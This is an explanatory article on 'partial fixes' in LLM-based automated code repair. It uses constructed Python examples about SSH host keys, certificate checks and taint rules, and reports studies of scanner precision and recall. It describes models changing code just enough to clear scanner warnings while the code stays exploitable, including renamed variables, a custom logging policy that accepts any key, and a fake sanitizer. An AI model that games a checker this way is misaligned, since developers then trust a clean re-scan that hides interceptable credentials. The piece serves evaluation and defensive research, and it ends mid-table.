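# Partial Fixes in Automated Code Repair: When the Scanner Warning Goes Away and a Related Weakness Stays

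## What is a partial fix, and how does a scanner warning lead to one?

A partial fix is a change to a program that removes a reported security weakness but leaves a closely related one open to attack. It is a known hazard of automated code repair. In such repair, a scanner, which is a tool that reads source code without running it, reports a weakness. A large language model then edits the code, and the scanner runs again to check whether the warning is gone. The lines below, written for illustration, come from a Python script that logs in to a file server over SSH, the protocol for encrypted remote logins. The minus sign marks the line the model removed, and the plus signs mark its replacement.

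```diff
 client = SSHClient()
 client.set_missing_host_key_policy(AutoAddPolicy)
-client.connect("files.example.com", username="backup", password="tulip-42")
+client.connect("files.example.com", username="backup",
+               password=os.environ["BACKUP_PASSWORD"])
```

The warning concerned the password, which anyone with a copy of the source could read. The edit fixes that by having the script read the password from its environment when it runs. But the second line has not changed. An SSH server proves its identity with a key, and `AutoAddPolicy` makes the client accept unknown keys. CodeQL's *Accepting unknown SSH host keys when using Paramiko* contrasts this policy with the safe one, `RejectPolicy`, which raises an error instead. An attacker who can intercept the connection can therefore pose as the file server, and the script will send them the same password that the edit removed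 from the source.

### Scanners, rules and findings

A scanner checks code against a list of rules, each describing a pattern in code or a path that data takes through a program. Scanners differ in how much of the program their rules cover. Bandit, a scanner for Python, turns a file into a syntax tree (the nested structure of its statements and calls) and checks that tree. Semgrep compares code with patterns that look much like the code itself. CodeQL stores the whole program in a database and follows data from one function to another, so a rule can match, for example, user input that ends up in a database query.

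When a rule matches, the scanner issues a finding. The sample finding in Bandit's *B507*, the documentation of its rule for unverified SSH host keys, includes the rule's identifier, a one-line message, a severity (high), a confidence (medium), a weakness type (CWE-295) and a location in a file. Severity rates the harm if the finding is real, and confidence rates how likely it is to be real. Users often set thresholds on both, so the same file can be clean in one set-up and flagged in another. Scanners also reuse each other's rules. Astral's *ssh-no-host-key-verification (S507)* documents the same host-key check in a different tool, derived from a Bandit plug-in, so matching findings from two scanners can come from the same rule.

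The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of weakness types. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Each entry has a number, a name, possible mitigations and links to related entries (MITRE, *New to CWE*). A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, not a single known vulnerability in a particular product, which gets a CVE number instead (OpenSSF, *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*).

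The script above has two weaknesses from this catalogue, CWE-798 (hard-coded credentials) and CWE-295 (improper certificate validation, which Bandit also uses for host key problems). They are different types of mistake, but they are related in this script because both expose the same password. No catalogue can list that relationship, because it depends on the particular program.

Precision and recall measure how reliable a scanner is. Suppose 8 of 20 programs are insecure, and a scanner flags 5 programs, 4 of them insecure. Its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Its recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags, here 4 of 8, or 50%.

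Precision and recall can be much further apart in real tests. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on model-written Python programs and compared the flags with separate security checks. One model produced 102 working programs on the SecEvalPlus benchmark, and about 89 of them failed a security test. The scanners flagged 6 programs, 5 of them insecure, so precision was 83% and recall was under 6%. The 83% is unimpressive because 87% of all the working programs were insecure. On RiskyPy, a benchmark whose makers chose tasks that tend to trigger scanner warnings, the scanners had 94% recall and 48% precision on a stronger model's programs.

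When a scanner has low precision, the model gets told to change code that was fine. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, reviewed 114 flagged files by hand and confirmed real problems in only 48. One false alarm was about a memory copy whose size was checked on a different line. Low recall is a more serious problem for partial fixes, because it makes the absence of a warning weak evidence of safety. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, took 654 Python files that neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged and had AI agents look for weaknesses and attack them. The attacks wholly or partly succeeded in 95 files, about one in seven. Many of the files came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the proportion may not hold for ordinary software.

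### The repair loop

Most systems that repair code from scanner findings follow some version of this procedure:

1. Scan the program and collect the findings.
2. Pass a finding to the model, usually with the code, the rule's message and the line number.
3. Let the model edit the code.
4. Re-scan the edited code. If the rule still fires, go back to step 2.
5. Run the program's tests to see whether it still works.
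6. Accept the edit, or give up when the budget of attempts runs out.

Among the systems that Lunghi and colleagues compared, FDSP gives the model Bandit's report, asks for several candidate fixes and refines the code with each until Bandit reports nothing. PromSec never shows the model the report and uses Bandit only as a score to improve and a signal to stop. Step 4 can also give a false result, because a scanner reports nothing on a file that it cannot parse, so an edit that breaks the syntax produces a clean re-scan. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard such candidates explicitly.

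The oracle is the final check of whether a repair counts as secure. In the loop above, the oracle is the scanner, which also supplied the instruction in step 2. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) call this the oracle-reuse problem, in which the same evidence is used first to guide the patch and then to judge it. An independent oracle, such as an attack that was not used in the repair, avoids this problem.

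With the SSH script, the re-scan no longer finds a password in the source, and the tests log in to a test server successfully. The loop accepts the edit without testing what happens when someone impersonates the server. Bandit has a rule for the remaining line, B507, so a re-scan with every rule enabled would report it. A loop would miss that finding if it checked only whether the original one was gone, or if it ignored findings below high confidence.

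### What counts as a partial fix

Before judging a repair, an evaluator has to declare which related weaknesses the evaluation will check besides the one reported. These weaknesses are called the neighbourhood of the finding. A repair is a partial fix if the rule no longer fires on the code it reported and the program still works, but an attacker can still exploit at least one weakness in the neighbourhood. A weakness that remains exploitable is called a residual weakness.

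The evaluator has to declare the related weakness before the repair, because most programs of any size have some flaw, and an evaluator who looked for one afterwards could label nearly every repair partial. The definition also requires an exploit that works, so a suspicious line of code is not enough.

Lunghi and colleagues call a repair "Silenced" if the rule no longer fires and the program works but is still insecure. This is the closest published category to a partial fix, but their check covers the whole program, so the category also includes repairs where the only remaining flaw is an unrelated one elsewhere. The number of silenced findings is therefore an upper bound on the number of partial fixes.

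Several other outcomes look similar from a distance.

| Outcome | Does the reported rule still fire? | Does the program work? | What can an attacker exploit afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix | No | Yes | Nothing in the neighbourhood |
| Partial fix | No | Yes | A related weakness that was there before |
| Failed fix | Usually | Usually | The reported weakness |
| Broken program | Usually not | No | Unclear, since attacks may fail only because the program does |
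| New weakness | No | Yes | Something that the edit created |
| Suppressed false alarm | No | Yes | Nothing, and there was nothing to repair |

Broken programs are common enough to distort results. BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires each server to accept connections on all network addresses, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting. In 79 of 83 cases, the models that Lunghi and colleagues tested followed the rule and removed the setting, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable to both users and attackers. People also write security fixes that break programs. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes an official patch that was meant to let patients open only their own appointments. The patch looks up the appointment's position in the patient's list and treats that position as true or false.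 PHP treats zero as false, so the patch can lock patients out of one of their own appointments.

Dismissing a warning as a false alarm is a strong claim. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, it asserts that no possible execution triggers the error, whereas confirming a bug takes just one execution that does. If the claim is right, there was no weakness and the case does not belong in the statistics on repair. If it is wrong, and the model has only added a comment that tells the scanner to skip the line, the fix has failed, because the re-scan is clean but the program is as vulnerable as before.

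### Four ways a residual weakness can relate to the finding

The ordering below is this reference's own and comes from none of the works cited. It runs from the closest relation to the loosest.

**The weakness can remain in a form the rule does not match.** The edit satisfies the rule, but a variant of the attack still works. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a case in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the target directory. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the target directory. But the check compares characters, and `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write into any neighbouring directory whose name began the same way. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later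 by comparing against the directory's path plus a separator. A scanner rule that looked only for unpacking code with no path check would have stopped firing in 2016.

**The same weakness at another place.** A file server may have several functions that build a file path from user input, and the scanner warning may identify only one. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that defence is harder than attack because an attacker needs only one such function, while the defender must fix them all without disabling downloads. The best of the eleven AI agents tested passed 67% of tasks on the first attempt. That figure doesn't measure how often fixes are partial, because the agents also had to find the weaknesses themselves.

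If the rule also matches the other place, a full re-scan will report it as a separate finding. The weakness then remains only if nobody asked for that repair. If the rule does not match there, the re-scan reports no findings.

A fix can be partial when a protection consists of several checks and the scanner's rule covers only one. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) gives file uploads as an example. A safe upload needs a file type check, a cleaned-up file name and a size limit, and few of the human or model-written samples in that study had all three. A repair that adds only the size limit to satisfy a rule leaves the other two missing. Validating a server's certificate similarly requires several checks, and a rule may cover only one of them.

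**Another weakness that exposes the same secret or data.** The SSH script is an example. This relation is the most open to dispute, since one could fairly say that the script had two bugs and the model fixed the one it was given. The argument for counting it is that the warning was about password disclosure, and an attacker can still obtain that password. But almost everything in a program uses some data, so an evaluator who includes this relation should name the secret in advance and report these cases separately from the other three relations.

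### The older distinction between plausible and correct patches

Program-repair research had a similar problem before language models, with tests instead of a scanner. Early systems such as GenProg searched for edits that made a failing test pass without breaking the others. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite. GenProg was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. Some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program exited without an error code, and 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. Some plausible patches introduced new buffer overflows. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*,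 pointed out that earlier evaluations used the same tests to build and judge patches, which made it impossible to tell a correct patch from one that merely fitted those tests.

*ComPass* (2026) defines a correct patch as a plausible one that behaves the same as the fix the developer intended, and calls every other plausible patch overfitting. In vulnerability repair, *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) defines a patch as plausible if the program compiles, the known attack no longer works and the program keeps its original functions. Such a patch may still be a symptom fix, which only blocks the known attack, rather than a root-cause fix, which removes the underlying defect.

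A partial fix is a plausible patch in this sense, with the re-scan as one of the checks it passes. The closest earlier category is "incomplete fixing", where some of the inputs that went wrong before the patch still go wrong after it. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this kind of overfitting from "regression introduction", where inputs that used to work now fail. Yu and colleagues automatically generated extra tests to reduce both. The tests helped against regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did very little against incomplete fixes, because they treated the unrepaired program's behavior as correct even for the inputs that triggered the bug.

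## What does a partial fix look like in code that should check certificates and host keys?

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a connection, but it does not establish who is at the other end. A client that doesn't check the server's identity can set up a properly encrypted connection to an attacker. In Python, one setting is often enough to turn this check off. Scanners flag that setting, but a model can clear the warning in several ways that leave the connection just as easy to attack, or only slightly harder.

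### What a client has to check

TLS is the protocol that secures HTTPS connections. The server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a hostname. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key. The client must check that a chain of signatures connects the certificate to a certificate authority (CA) it already trusts, that the name in the certificate matches the hostname it asked for, and that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period.

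An interceptor is someone who can get between the client and the server, for example by running the Wi-Fi network. PyCharm Security's *PAR100* mentions forged DNS answers and forged IP addresses as other ways to send a client to the wrong machine. If the client skips a check, the interceptor can open one encrypted connection to the client and another to the real server, and pass data between them. The session looks normal from both ends, but the interceptor can read and change everything in it.

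| Check that the client skips | Certificate that an interceptor can use |
|---|---|
| Trusted chain | A home-made one with the server's name in it |
| Hostname | A genuine one for any domain that the interceptor controls |
| Validity dates | An expired one for the real server, if the interceptor has its private key |

A client that checks the certificate chain but not the hostname will accept a valid certificate for any domain. Anyone who owns a domain can get a genuine certificate for it, often for free, so an attacker can use one to impersonate the server. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes a phone app for Unitree's robots that had the hostname check switched off. An interceptor could read login tokens and device identifiers while the app treated the connection as trusted.

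Partial checks are common in human-written code. *Okara* (2026), a system that finds these flaws in Android apps, extracted 7,375 snippets of faulty validation code from 3,944 apps. Many accepted any certificate. Others did only one check, such as looking at the dates or searching for a string in the certificate's subject field. Anyone can make a certificate that passes either check, because the maker chooses the dates and the subject.

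SSH normally works without certificate authorities. Each server has its own key pair, called the host key, and the client compares the public half with a list of known keys, usually in a file named `known_hosts`. According to *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022), when a server is not on the list, the common SSH program OpenSSH displays a fingerprint, a short hash of the key, and asks the user whether to accept it. If the user agrees, OpenSSH stores the key permanently. When a script runs unattended, nobody can answer that question, so the script's author has to decide in advance what it should do with an unknown key.

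In Paramiko, a Python library for SSH, that decision is called the missing host key policy. According to the source code in *client.py*, Paramiko sets up the encrypted connection, looks for the server's name among the keys that the program has loaded, and then logs in. If the server is listed with a different key, Paramiko raises an error under any policy. If the server isn't listed, Paramiko calls the policy. `RejectPolicy`, the default, raises an error. `WarningPolicy` issues a warning and continues, and `AutoAddPolicy` adds the key to the list and continues. Paramiko sends the password after this step, so the policy is the password's only protection when the server isn't listed.

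With `AutoAddPolicy`, Paramiko saves new host keys to disk only if the program has first loaded a key file with `load_host_keys`. A script that never does so starts every run with an empty list, so it can't detect that a server's key has changed since the last run. Some people, including in Erle Robotics' tutorial *Python Networking Gitbook Free*, treat the policy as "trust on first use", where the client accepts a new key once and rejects the connection if the key ever changes.

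### Example 1: the password moves and the host key check stays off

All three examples here are constructed. The first is the backup script from the previous section, as it stands after the repair:

```python
import os
from paramiko import AutoAddPolicy, SSHClient

client = SSHClient()
client.set_missing_host_key_policy(AutoAddPolicy)
client.connect("files.example.com", username="backup",
               password=os.environ["BACKUP_PASSWORD"])
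```

An attack on this version goes as follows:

1. The interceptor answers for `files.example.com` with their own SSH server and their own host key.
2. The script has loaded no keys, so Paramiko finds no entry for the server and calls `AutoAddPolicy`, which accepts the key.
3. Paramiko first tries to log in with any private keys it finds on the machine. The interceptor's server turns them all down and offers password login.
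4. Paramiko sends the password through an encrypted connection that ends at the interceptor.
5. The interceptor logs in to the real server with that password and relays the session, so the backup succeeds and nobody notices.

The edit looks finished because it did reduce the risk. An attacker now needs a position on the network, not just a copy of the source code.

A model might go further and replace the password with a private key file. The client then signs a message tied to the current session and never reveals the private key, so the interceptor gets no credential to reuse. The interceptor can still accept the login and collect the backup files.

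| How the repaired script logs in | Does the password warning remain? | Do the host key rules fire? | What does an interceptor get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password from the environment | No | Yes | The password and the whole session |
| Password typed at a prompt | No | Yes | The password and the whole session |
| Private key file | No | Yes | The files that the script uploads |
| Password from the environment, with the genuine host key loaded and `RejectPolicy` | No | No | Nothing |

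The third column covers Bandit's B507, CodeQL's host key query, and S507 in Ruff, Astral's tool for finding errors and style problems in Python code. All three rules currently match the remaining line.

The script imports `AutoAddPolicy` by name, and until December 2023 Bandit's B507 rule recognised the policy only in dotted forms such as `client.AutoAddPolicy`. *Handle variant in how policy is passed in paramiko* (Brown, 2023) extended the rule to plain names on December 12. A full re-scan with an older copy of Bandit therefore finds no host key problem, although the script is just as vulnerable.

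The other two tools have had similar gaps. In *feat(rules): implement flake8-bandit S507 (ssh_no_host_key_verification)*, mkniewallner (2023) added the rule to Ruff on September 20, 2023, and a follow-up eight days later extended it to policies imported from Paramiko's top-level package. In *Merge pull request #5251 from tausbn/python-port-missing-host-key-validation-query*, yoff (2021) merged a version of CodeQL's query that looked for the policies only under `paramiko.client`. By 2025 CodeQL also flagged `paramiko.AutoAddPolicy()`. Comparing repair results from different years therefore requires knowing which scanner version produced them.

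### Example 2: the policy changes and the unknown key still gets in

Now suppose the scanner reports the `AutoAddPolicy` line itself. An easy edit is to change the policy to `WarningPolicy`, which sounds safer. In an unattended job, however, the warning goes to a log and Paramiko sends the password immediately afterwards, so anyone who reads the log learns about the theft too late. CodeQL advises against both policies for this reason. All three rules match both names, so the repair loop would send this edit back to the model.

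The next attempt may be a class of the model's own:

```python
class LogUnknownKey(MissingHostKeyPolicy):
    def missing_host_key(self, client, hostname, key):
        logging.warning("Unrecognised host key for %s", hostname)

client.set_missing_host_key_policy(LogUnknownKey())
```

`LogUnknownKey` does the same thing as `WarningPolicy`, although its descriptive name and log entry make it look like deliberate security work. According to Paramiko's *Client* documentation, a policy accepts a key by returning and must raise an exception to reject one. `LogUnknownKey` returns, so it accepts the key.

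None of the three rules is written to match it. Bandit compares the name in the call with two names, `AutoAddPolicy` and `WarningPolicy`, so it would also miss `AutoAddPolicy` if the class were assigned to a variable and passed that way. CodeQL's query follows the imported class through the program, so it can still detect a class passed in a variable, but the 2021 source lists the same two classes. The test results in mkniewallner's *fix(rules): detect policy instances in S507* (2023) also cover only those two.

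| Edit | B507 | S507 | CodeQL | What happens when someone impersonates the server? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `WarningPolicy` | Fires | Fires | Fires | Paramiko issues a warning and sends the password | Failed fix |
| `LogUnknownKey` | No match | No match | No match | Paramiko logs a line and sends the password | Failed fix with a clean re-scan |
| A custom policy that accepts unknown keys only from the company's own network | No match | No match | No match | The password is safe from outsiders, but not from an interceptor inside the network | Partial fix |
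| `RejectPolicy` with no keys loaded | No match | No match | No match | Paramiko refuses to connect, and refuses the real server too | Broken program |
| `AutoAddPolicy` kept, genuine key loaded | Fires | Fires | Fires | Paramiko finds the wrong key and refuses to connect | Secure for this server, with the warning still there |
| `RejectPolicy` with the genuine key loaded | No match | No match | No match | Paramiko refuses to connect | Full fix |

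The network-based policy comes from the Erle Robotics tutorial, which suggests that a program could accept unknown keys from machines on its own subnet and reject all others. This excludes most potential attackers, but not those who have already broken into a machine on that subnet. How much that risk matters depends on the company and can't be determined by a scanner rule.

Astral's documentation recommends `RejectPolicy` alone as the replacement, and CodeQL's gives it as the safe example. Neither snippet loads any known keys, so both would refuse every server if run exactly as written. They are fine as illustrations of a rule, but a model that copies one into a working script will clear the warning and stop the backups.

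Keeping `AutoAddPolicy` with the genuine key loaded gives the opposite result, a warning on code that is safe for that server. Paramiko checks loaded keys before it applies the policy, so it raises an error if an impostor presents a different key. I think the warning still has some use, because this protection is fragile. If the program calls `load_system_host_keys()` without a file name and Paramiko cannot read the user's default key file, it continues without an error and loads no keys. The script then accepts any server's key under `AutoAddPolicy`, whereas `RejectPolicy` would stop it from connecting.

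The full repair names the file explicitly, so that a missing file causes an error:

```python
client = SSHClient()
client.load_system_host_keys("/etc/backup/known_hosts")
client.set_missing_host_key_policy(RejectPolicy)
```

### Example 3: certificate checks that come back only in part

The third script fetches invoices from a company's internal server. It sends a bearer token, a secret that gives access to anyone who presents it.

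```python
reply = requests.get("https://billing.corp.example/invoices",
                     headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token},
                     verify=False)
```

The scanner flags `verify=False`. According to the `requests` documentation, quoted in Pixee's *Verify SSL Certificates for Requests*, this setting makes the library accept any certificate, even if it has expired or has the wrong hostname. Suppose the developer used it because the company runs its own CA, which `requests` does not trust by default, and the call fails without the setting.

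One possible edit moves the setting to a session object, which holds options for a series of requests:

```python
session = requests.Session()
session.verify = False
reply = session.get("https://billing.corp.example/invoices",
                    headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token})
```

This is just as insecure as before, and it can affect more requests. Sourcery's *Python Requests Disabled Certificate Validation Vulnerability* notes that the setting applies to every request in the session, so later calls to other servers lose their checks too. Bandit's *B501* doesn't flag this code, because its source code only tests whether the `verify` argument in calls such as `requests.get` is `False`. Here the `False` is in an assignment, and the call has no `verify` argument.

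A more careful edit builds its own TLS settings and passes them to `httpx`, another HTTP library:

```python
context = ssl.create_default_context()
context.load_verify_locations("/etc/ssl/corp-ca.pem")
context.check_hostname = False
reply = httpx.get("https://billing.corp.example/invoices",
                  headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token},
                  verify=context)
```

The client now requires an unexpired certificate from a trusted authority, so it rejects one that an interceptor made themselves. But the default settings also trust the public authorities, and the third line turns off the hostname check. An interceptor can get a certificate for their own domain, present it as the billing server's, and receive the token. If the client trusted only the company's CA, the attack would be harder but still possible with a certificate from that CA, perhaps one stolen from another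 machine in the building.

The full repair is shorter than either of these. It keeps the original call and replaces `verify=False` with `verify="/etc/ssl/corp-ca.pem"`. The library then does all three checks and trusts only the certificate authorities in that file.

| Edit | B501 | S501 (Ruff) | CodeQL | What can an attacker still do? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `session.verify = False` | No match | Not a documented case | Not a documented case | Take the token with a home-made certificate | Failed fix with a clean re-scan |
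| Certificate required, hostname check off | No match | Not a documented case | Not a documented case | Take the token with a genuine certificate for another domain | Partial fix |
| `verify=False` deleted | No match | No match | No match | Nothing, but the script cannot connect | Broken program |
| Company CA file supplied | No match | No match | No match | Nothing, if the file is the right one | Full fix |

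The entries for Ruff and CodeQL are based on their documentation. Astral's *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)* and CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation* both describe requests that turn verification off in the call itself. CodeQL's standard code-scanning suite includes the host key query but not the certificate query, so a project that runs only that suite would get no warning even for the original line. Code Pathfinder's *Certificate Validation Disabled (verify=False)* documents a rule that also covers `check_hostname = False`, so the second edit could pass a re-scan with one company's tool and fail with another's.

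The standard repair is to delete `verify=False`. Astral suggests it, and *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses two snippets that differ only in this argument as its example of a fix by deletion. Deleting it is a full fix for a public website but causes a connection error with the billing server. A developer, or the next round of the repair loop, may respond by turning verification off again somewhere the rule does not cover.

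### Why the code does not contain the repair

Both full repairs depend on information from outside the program. A server generates its host key at random, so the key can't be worked out from the backup script. Paramiko performs the cryptographic part of the check, but according to its documentation, the client's author must make sure that the key is the expected one. Similarly, the billing script contains the server's address but not the CA certificate or any reason to trust that certificate.

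Sometimes the repository already contains the server's host key, for example in a `known_hosts` file that another script uses. Otherwise it has to come from elsewhere. An administrator can read the key's fingerprint on the server's own console, or the system that set up the server can record the key. Fingerprints can also be published in DNS records, which *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* examines. The client has to be able to authenticate the DNS response, because an interceptor who can forge the response can also forge the fingerprint.

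An AI agent with network access can't verify a server's identity by connecting to it and copying whatever key it presents, because the agent's connection is as open to interception as the script's. One of the agent tasks in *AuthorityLens* (2026) requires the agent to retrieve a server's host key and match it to a registered one, "without treating retrieval as establishing trust". If an interceptor is present when the agent copies the key, the repaired script will accept the interceptor and reject the real server. The code would still contain `RejectPolicy` and a loaded key file, so it would pass every scanner rule in this section. Downloading a CA certificate over an unverified connection has the same flaw.

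A model that hasn't been given the server's key can still write code that requires it. The script can read the path of the key file from its configuration and stop with a clear error if the file is absent. I think this is the right edit here, but a repair loop may well reject it. If the tests connect to a server whose key is not on any list, the strict version fails and `LogUnknownKey` passes, so the tests favour the insecure edit. Whoever writes the tests can prevent this by providing the server's key along with the server.

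### Published cases

In at least one published case, a model produced the result in Example 1. In *SOSecure*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025) gave gpt-4o-mini code along with related Stack Overflow discussions, and asked it to find and fix security flaws. One piece of code logged in over SSH with a hard-coded password and `AutoAddPolicy`. The model changed the code to prompt for the password but left the policy alone. CodeQL still flagged the host key problem, which none of the retrieved discussions had mentioned.

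The end result matches the constructed example, but the model reached it differently. It had not been given a finding about the password, nor had it received CodeQL's finding about the host key. Measured against CodeQL's finding, the repair failed, and the scanner caught the failure. The case shows that a model can fix the more familiar of two related weaknesses and stop there. It is a single anecdote from a small model that is now well out of date, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

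There seems to be no published case of a model clearing a `verify=False` finding but leaving part of certificate validation off. The closest is a different failure that Mukherjee and Hellendoorn describe, in which the code had certificate and hostname checks on but still allowed an outdated version of TLS. Lunghi and colleagues recorded what happened after each Semgrep warning, but they provide no evidence either way because only 11 of their 225 rules ever interrupted a model's work, and none of those concerns certificates or host keys.

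## Why can a warning disappear while the code stays insecure?

An edit can clear a scanner finding by removing the weakness, or by changing the code just enough that the rule no longer matches it. The re-scan is clean in both cases. The way the rule works determines how small the second kind of change can be.

### Rules that match the syntax tree

Bandit's *B105* check warns about possible hard-coded passwords. It triggers when a program assigns a string written directly in the code to a variable whose name suggests a password, or compares such a string with such a variable. In Bandit's source code, a name qualifies if it is a word such as `password`, `pwd` or `token`, or contains one set off from the rest of the name by an underscore.

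```python
db_password = "tulip-42"    # fires
dbpassword = "tulip-42"     # no match
db_login = "tulip-42"       # no match
token = ","                 # fires, although a comma is no secret
```

The first three lines expose the same password. A model that renames a variable while tidying up the code can clear the warning as a side effect.

Rules of this kind work best when the whole mistake is visible in one place, as with the host key policies that Bandit's B507 flags. They are much weaker when the danger depends on where a value came from. A call to `eval`, which runs text as code, has the same syntax tree whether the programmer or a stranger supplied the text. Semgrep's ordinary search rules can also recognize some equivalent code written differently and work out constant values, but they still match a pattern in one place.

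### Rules that follow data

Data-flow rules check where a value came from. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* describes a graph in which nodes are the parts of a program that carry values at runtime and edges show where those values can go. Taint tracking adds edges for values derived from other values. If `x` is tainted because it comes from a user, and the program computes `y = x + 1`, then `y` is tainted too.

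A taint rule in Semgrep names sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where it can do harm. It can also name sanitizers, which are functions that make the data safe. The rule fires when tainted data gets from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. This constructed example has a source on its second line and a sink on its third:

```python
def report():
    name = request.args["name"]
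    os.system("make-report " + name)
```

A visitor who sends `x; rm -rf data` as the name gets a second command executed on the server. Now suppose a model reorganises the code:

```python
def make_report(name):
    os.system("make-report " + name)

def report():
    make_report(request.args["name"])
```

The attack still works, but a rule for this pattern finds nothing because Semgrep's standard engine follows data only within a single function, and here the source and the sink are in different functions. Semgrep's Pro version can follow data between functions, and so can CodeQL queries that use global data flow.

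A sanitizer can also clear the finding without making the code safe. Semgrep treats any expression that matches the sanitizer pattern as safe and doesn't check what the function does. If the rule lists `clean(...)` as a sanitizer, a model can write a function called `clean` that strips spaces but leaves semicolons in place. The rule stops firing, but a visitor can still inject a command by writing it without spaces.

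The engines have further gaps by design. According to Semgrep's *data flow overview*, the engine does not track individual elements of a list and may lose data that reaches a variable through a pointer. It skips language features it doesn't support without failing. It also treats every path through the code as possible, which causes false alarms. CodeQL's documentation lists similar difficulties, such as library functions whose source code is unavailable and calls whose target is unknown until the program runs.

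Neither kind of rule can match code that is missing, such as a check on whether a user is allowed to open a file. Lunghi and colleagues note that pattern-based rules don't detect missing authorisation checks or flaws in business logic.

More elaborate analysis does not guarantee better recall. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers labelled 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised. CodeQL, whose analysis is more elaborate than Semgrep's, found 34% of the vulnerable programs with 67% precision, while Semgrep found 54% with 52% precision. Semgrep and the reviewers agreed on only 65% of the programs, although Semgrep rated 60% secure overall and the reviewers 61%. The labels covered only the weakness that each task was meant to provoke, so the tools may have correctly found other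 weaknesses that the study could not assess.

One program in that study resembles a partial fix. The model restricted redirects to `example.com` by checking the address against a pattern, and neither scanner flagged the result. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass the check, even though a browser treats `example.com` as a user name and goes to `evil.com`. The model fixed this after the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects and encoding tricks.

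### Testing what scanner guidance achieves

Lunghi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens when models act on scanner findings. They gave Semgrep or Bandit findings to three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) and judged the resulting programs by other means. They chose three benchmarks that differ in how scanner findings relate to real insecurity. The last two columns of the table describe working programs that the models wrote without guidance, and each range spans the three models.

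| Benchmark | Python tasks | How it judges security | Insecure programs | Insecure programs that a scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% |
| BaxBench | 84 | Live exploits against the running server | 41.0–66.7% | 32.4–87.5% |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model acting as judge | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, perfectly repairing every flagged program would still leave more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. Many of its tasks involve weaknesses with no recognisable pattern in the code. RiskyPy is at the other extreme because its tasks were chosen because they trigger warnings. The 87.5% on BaxBench comes from a model that produced only 12 working applications. For DeepSeek on BaxBench, exploits succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all working ones, so a flag did not help identify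 the exploitable applications.

The study compared several ways of using the findings. FDSP is the fullest version of the repair loop. Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, introduced it as follows:

1. The model writes a program and Bandit scans it.
2. The model reads Bandit's report and proposes several remedies. For a database query open to injection, these might be a parameterised query, a list of approved table names, or a library that builds queries safely.
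3. The model rewrites the program using one remedy, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If Bandit still reports a problem, the model moves on to the next remedy.
5. The loop ends when Bandit reports nothing or the remedies run out.

Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP separately with Bandit and with Semgrep. They also added two strategies of their own, Steering and Comment, that intervene while the model is writing code. In Steering, Semgrep checks the code after each line. If it reports a finding, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the finding and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same finding recurs, the model starts the program over, because an early choice such as an imported library may be the cause. After five rollbacks, the model finishes without the scanner. Comment works similarly, but puts the scanner's message into the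 code as a comment that the model will avoid the issue.

Self-Refine served as a control. The model criticises and revises its own program without a scanner, so the results show how much of any improvement comes just from trying again.

The tasks were single-file Python tasks and involved few of Semgrep's rules. None of the models worked as an agent that could explore a project or run its own tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is recent but not among the strongest models, and the Qwen2.5 models are considerably older. The results are therefore good evidence of how scanner feedback can mislead a repair system, but weak evidence of how often that happens with the best current agents.

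### More clean programs, few more secure ones

The next table shows the percentage-point change in results on RiskyPy with guidance, compared with the same model unguided. The first number in each cell is the change in the share of programs that work and neither scanner flags. The second is the change in the share that work and the judge rates secure.

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
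|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / **+13.7** |
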